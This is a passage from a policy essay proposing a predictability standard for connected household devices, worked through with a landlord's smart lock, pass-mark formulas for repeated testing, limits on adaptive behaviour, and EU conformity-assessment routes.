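None of these rules generally requires a maker to explain what a household device does without being asked. Competition alone is unlikely to fill this gap, because buyers can't tell in a shop how a lock will behave after months of use. A maker that works hard to make its devices predictable therefore has trouble proving that they are. Better labels in shops wouldn't help lodgers and guests, who live with devices that somebody else bought.

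A standard could address this with eight requirements. The list is a synthesis, since nobody has proposed all of it together, but most of its parts have a source:

1. *A plain statement of what the device does unprompted.* This extends ETSI's rule about sensing to actions. Woods and Sarter's findings on automation surprises support it.
2. *A declared operating envelope.* Pan and colleagues require one for any reliability claim. Alglave points out that the chip designer Arm already publishes the permitted behaviour of its processors without revealing how they work inside, and asks whether AI companies could do the same.
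3. *Repeated runs of the same task, with pass marks that rise with the possible harm.* Rabanser and colleagues propose repeated runs and suggest that organisations could set minimum scores before an AI agent moves from a trial to real use. The link to harm resembles the integrity levels of IEC 61508.
4. *Notice of changes in behaviour, and a way to reverse them.* ETSI recommends notice when installing an update will disrupt a device's basic functions. EU consumer law already has a model for reversal, described below.
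5. *Basic functions without the internet.* ETSI recommends this, and a predictability standard could require it.
6. *A working override.* Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems. Alglave similarly wants a safe return to manual handling when a system fails or is uncertain.
7. *A log of actions and their causes that the owner can read.* The Cyber Resilience Act requires a log for security and the Machinery Regulation requires one for safety. This one would be for the household.
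8. *Retesting after updates.* Pan and colleagues call for this. Rabanser and colleagues also want testers to repeat their tests over time, because an agent's surroundings can change even if the agent doesn't.

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services is the model for reversal. If a company changes a digital service and leaves a customer more than slightly worse off, it generally has to give notice, and the customer can end the contract free of charge. The customer loses that right if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and it still works as promised. The directive covers apps and online services, not software that comes inside a device, but the same rule would have suited the owners whose refrigerator doors began to show advertisements.

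ETSI expects future versions of EN 303 645 to make some of today's recommendations mandatory. That may be the quickest way to introduce the fifth requirement, since manufacturers already know the standard and the change would mostly replace "should" with "shall" for devices that people depend on.

### A lock that meets the list

Suppose a landlord fits a connected lock to a front door that a lodger also uses. Seven of the eight requirements could look like this:

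| Requirement | For the lock |
|---|---|
| Statement | A card by the door reads "Locks at 11 p.m. and when the last registered phone leaves. Never unlocks by itself." |
| Operating envelope | −15 to 40 °C, with the bolt lined up to within 3 mm and the battery above 10% |
| Changes | Everyone with a key or code hears about a new locking time a week ahead, and the landlord can restore the old one |
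| No internet | The key, the keypad and the 11 p.m. schedule still work |
| Override | The inside handle always opens the door |
| Log | "11:00 p.m., locked, schedule" |
| Retesting | The maker repeats the affected tests before releasing an update |

If the log names the person whose code opened the door, the landlord can follow the lodger's movements. It would be better for the log to record the action and its cause by default, and leave out the person.

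The statement is also harder to keep to than it looks. "When the last registered phone leaves" is true only if the phones report correctly, and a guest without a registered phone could be in the garden at the time. The maker would have to add a sentence about guests or change the lock's behaviour. The maker might notice such a problem while writing the statement, before any testing.

The remaining requirement, repeated runs, needs a pass mark. One way to set it is to decide how much harm failures may do on average per command. If this is *B* and one failure does harm *L*, the failure rate *p* must satisfy

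*p* ≤ *B* / *L*

Suppose the standard allows an average loss of 0.6 seconds, or 0.01 minutes, per command. With the rule of three from the previous section, and one test every 30 seconds on a single lock, this gives:

| Failure | Harm, in minutes of someone's time | Highest failure rate | Tests without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has to repeat a command | 1 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
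| The lodger can't get in for an hour | 60 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 6 days |
| The door unlocks by itself | 60,000 | 1 in 6 million | 18 million | 17 years |

The last row is based on the cautious assumption that every spontaneous unlocking leads to a burglary that does 1,000 hours' worth of harm. Testing the whole lock for 17 years is impractical, and testing a hundred locks for two months would wear out their motors. The maker could instead use a small, separate chip that opens the bolt only after confirming that a key or code is valid. The tester can then examine the chip's simple program and ignore the app.

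The 0.6-second allowance is a choice, not a scientific finding. A lock that handles eight commands a day and just meets the second pass mark would shut someone out about once every two years. Some lodgers would find that too often, particularly in winter, and a committee that included them would probably choose a lower figure. Injuries shouldn't be converted into minutes, so it makes more sense to use the existing safety standards for them.

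### Devices that keep adapting

Testing a lock once may be enough if its behaviour doesn't change, but a lock that learns its owner's habits may behave differently a month after passing the test. *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability* (Smith, 2022) discusses this problem for autonomous systems in general.

At the top of Smith's pyramid, regulators require complete certainty that a system is very safe. Engineers verify every change under all conditions, trained operators follow strict procedures, and liability is clear. Smith argues that complex software has made this unachievable. Lower down the pyramid, regulators instead set a threshold of acceptable risk, and makers use tests and other evidence to argue that their system meets it.

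A system can later fall back below the threshold if an accident reveals a hidden fault, or if the maker sells it for use in a new environment or connects it to other systems. Smith's example is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's blood. The United States recorded 56,000 incidents with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, including injuries and deaths. The regulator responded by suggesting better software validation, asking for explicit safety arguments and talking to makers earlier in the design process.

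Systems that learn may fall short more often, and Smith expects that regulators and makers will have to respond closer to real time than once a decade. The proposal is continuous assurance, with checks that keep running while the system adapts and a threshold that stays high.

The pyramid is a useful picture, but the essay gives no figure for the threshold and no procedure for staying above it. For a household device, the simplest procedure would be to limit what it can learn. Suppose the lock may change its locking time by up to ten minutes a week, but only between 10:30 and 11:30 p.m. The maker can test the earliest and latest times instead of every possible schedule. The lodger knows that scheduled locking will never happen before 10:30, even if they can't predict the exact minute.

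Alglave draws a similar distinction between two kinds of AI agent. Bounded agents work within fixed limits on what they can see and do, while adaptive agents can go beyond them, but only as far as explicit rules allow. Alglave considers even bounded agents hard to build with today's language models, which can fail to follow their instructions. Makers should therefore enforce the lock's limits in ordinary software that the learning part can't change.

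Continuous checks are still useful within the limits. The maker could count how often people use the keypad within five minutes after the door locks automatically, which suggests that it locked too early. If this happens on more than, say, 2% of nights, the lock could go back to locking at 11 p.m. and notify everyone in the house.

### When nobody reviews the action

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an AI system should have to be more reliable the more it does without human review. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but nobody checks an automated customer service agent's reply before the customer reads it. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works without review.

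The formula for the lock's pass mark can include this. If a person reviews each action and catches a share *r* of the mistakes, only the remaining mistakes do harm, so the limit becomes

*p* ≤ *B* / ((1 − *r*) × *L*)

Suppose the lock shows the landlord the prompt "Lock the door now?" and the landlord catches nine out of ten mistakes. The permitted error rate for shutting out the lodger then rises from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600, and the test takes 15 hours instead of 6 days.

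Autonomy isn't a good guide by itself, though, so a standard should set requirements by both harm and autonomy. A lamp that switches itself on at sunset is fully autonomous but does almost no harm when it fails, while a lock that needs the landlord's approval can still do serious harm if the landlord approves without thinking. *r* is also likely to fall over time, since people who supervised steady automation in Parasuraman's experiments missed many failures. A standard should therefore give credit for human review only if tests show that people catch the mistakes.

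### Objections

**Small makers would pay more per device.** If testing a lock costs €30,000, a hypothetical figure, it adds €30 to each lock for a maker that sells 1,000 and 30 cents for one that sells 100,000. Some small makers would leave the market. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act addresses the same problem by exempting small firms from fines for missing its 24-hour reporting deadline and by allowing the Commission to introduce a simpler documentation form for them. A predictability standard could reduce the cost further by providing free test software and requiring little for low-harm devices. A lamp might need only the plain statement and a few hundred test runs. Small lock makers would still pay more per lock than large ones, but it would be wrong to exempt them, because a lock that fails exposes a home to burglary whatever the size of its maker.

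A maker that has to retest and announce every change may make fewer of them. This could slow improvement, particularly in voice assistants, which have improved through frequent updates. But the 18,000 lock tests take only 15 hours on ten locks, and an update that doesn't affect locking needn't repeat them. Reversing updates is harder, since a maker can't keep every old version secure for ever. Instead of the old software, the standard could require makers to keep the old behaviour, such as the 11 p.m. schedule, as a setting. Makers could be allowed to withdraw the setting after a year or two with notice.

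**Makers would design products to pass the test.** Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can improve a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures. A maker could program a lock specifically for the published test situations, or declare an envelope so narrow that it covers conditions on the test bench but often not those on a real door. Testers can counter the first by changing the situations each time and comparing the results with failures in people's homes. The standard could address the second by setting a minimum envelope for each type of product, so that every outdoor lock has to work in frost. Neither remedy is perfect, but a maker that games such a test still has to build a lock that works in many frosty situations.

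**Standards are slower than products.** The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its last product rules will apply from 2028, while Google plans to update Gemini for Home every couple of weeks. A standard that described how to build a language-model assistant would be out of date before publication. One that described outcomes would last longer, which is why ETSI wrote EN 303 645 mainly in those terms. A requirement such as "the lock never unlocks by itself" can apply to any lock, whatever its age or software.

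Raposo (2026) argues more broadly in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendments mostly provided more time. If that is right, it is a reason to start with a short list of household requirements that makers can already meet. The plain statement, the readable log and the offline functions need no new research. Nobody has yet agreed on the pass marks or shown that locks that meet them surprise people less, so those still need research.

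### Who could check

Testers already exist for most of the list. *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, describes a companion to EN 303 645 with test cases for every provision. Manufacturers can run the tests themselves or pay a laboratory to do so. A predictability standard could work the same way, with self-assessment for lamps and laboratory tests for locks, ovens and heaters.

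The Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar division. Its list of important products includes smart door locks and general-purpose home assistants. Makers can assess these products themselves if they fully apply recognised standards. Otherwise, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for this work. If a notified body has approved a design, the maker must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance and get further approval for them. That procedure would suit retesting after updates.

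The Act is a poor model in one respect, because a notified body generally needs the maker's agreement to publish its report. That restriction may be reasonable for reports on security weaknesses, but a predictability report is of little use to owners who don't have access to it, so the envelope, the pass marks and the results should be public.

Public authorities would have to check that makers keep their promises after the sale. From December 2027, the Act will let them inspect one type of product in several countries at once. For a predictability standard, they could buy locks from ordinary shops, install the latest update and rerun the tests. Consumer organisations could run the part that needs no laboratory by giving the card by the door to 50 people who have never used the lock and asking them what the lock will do.
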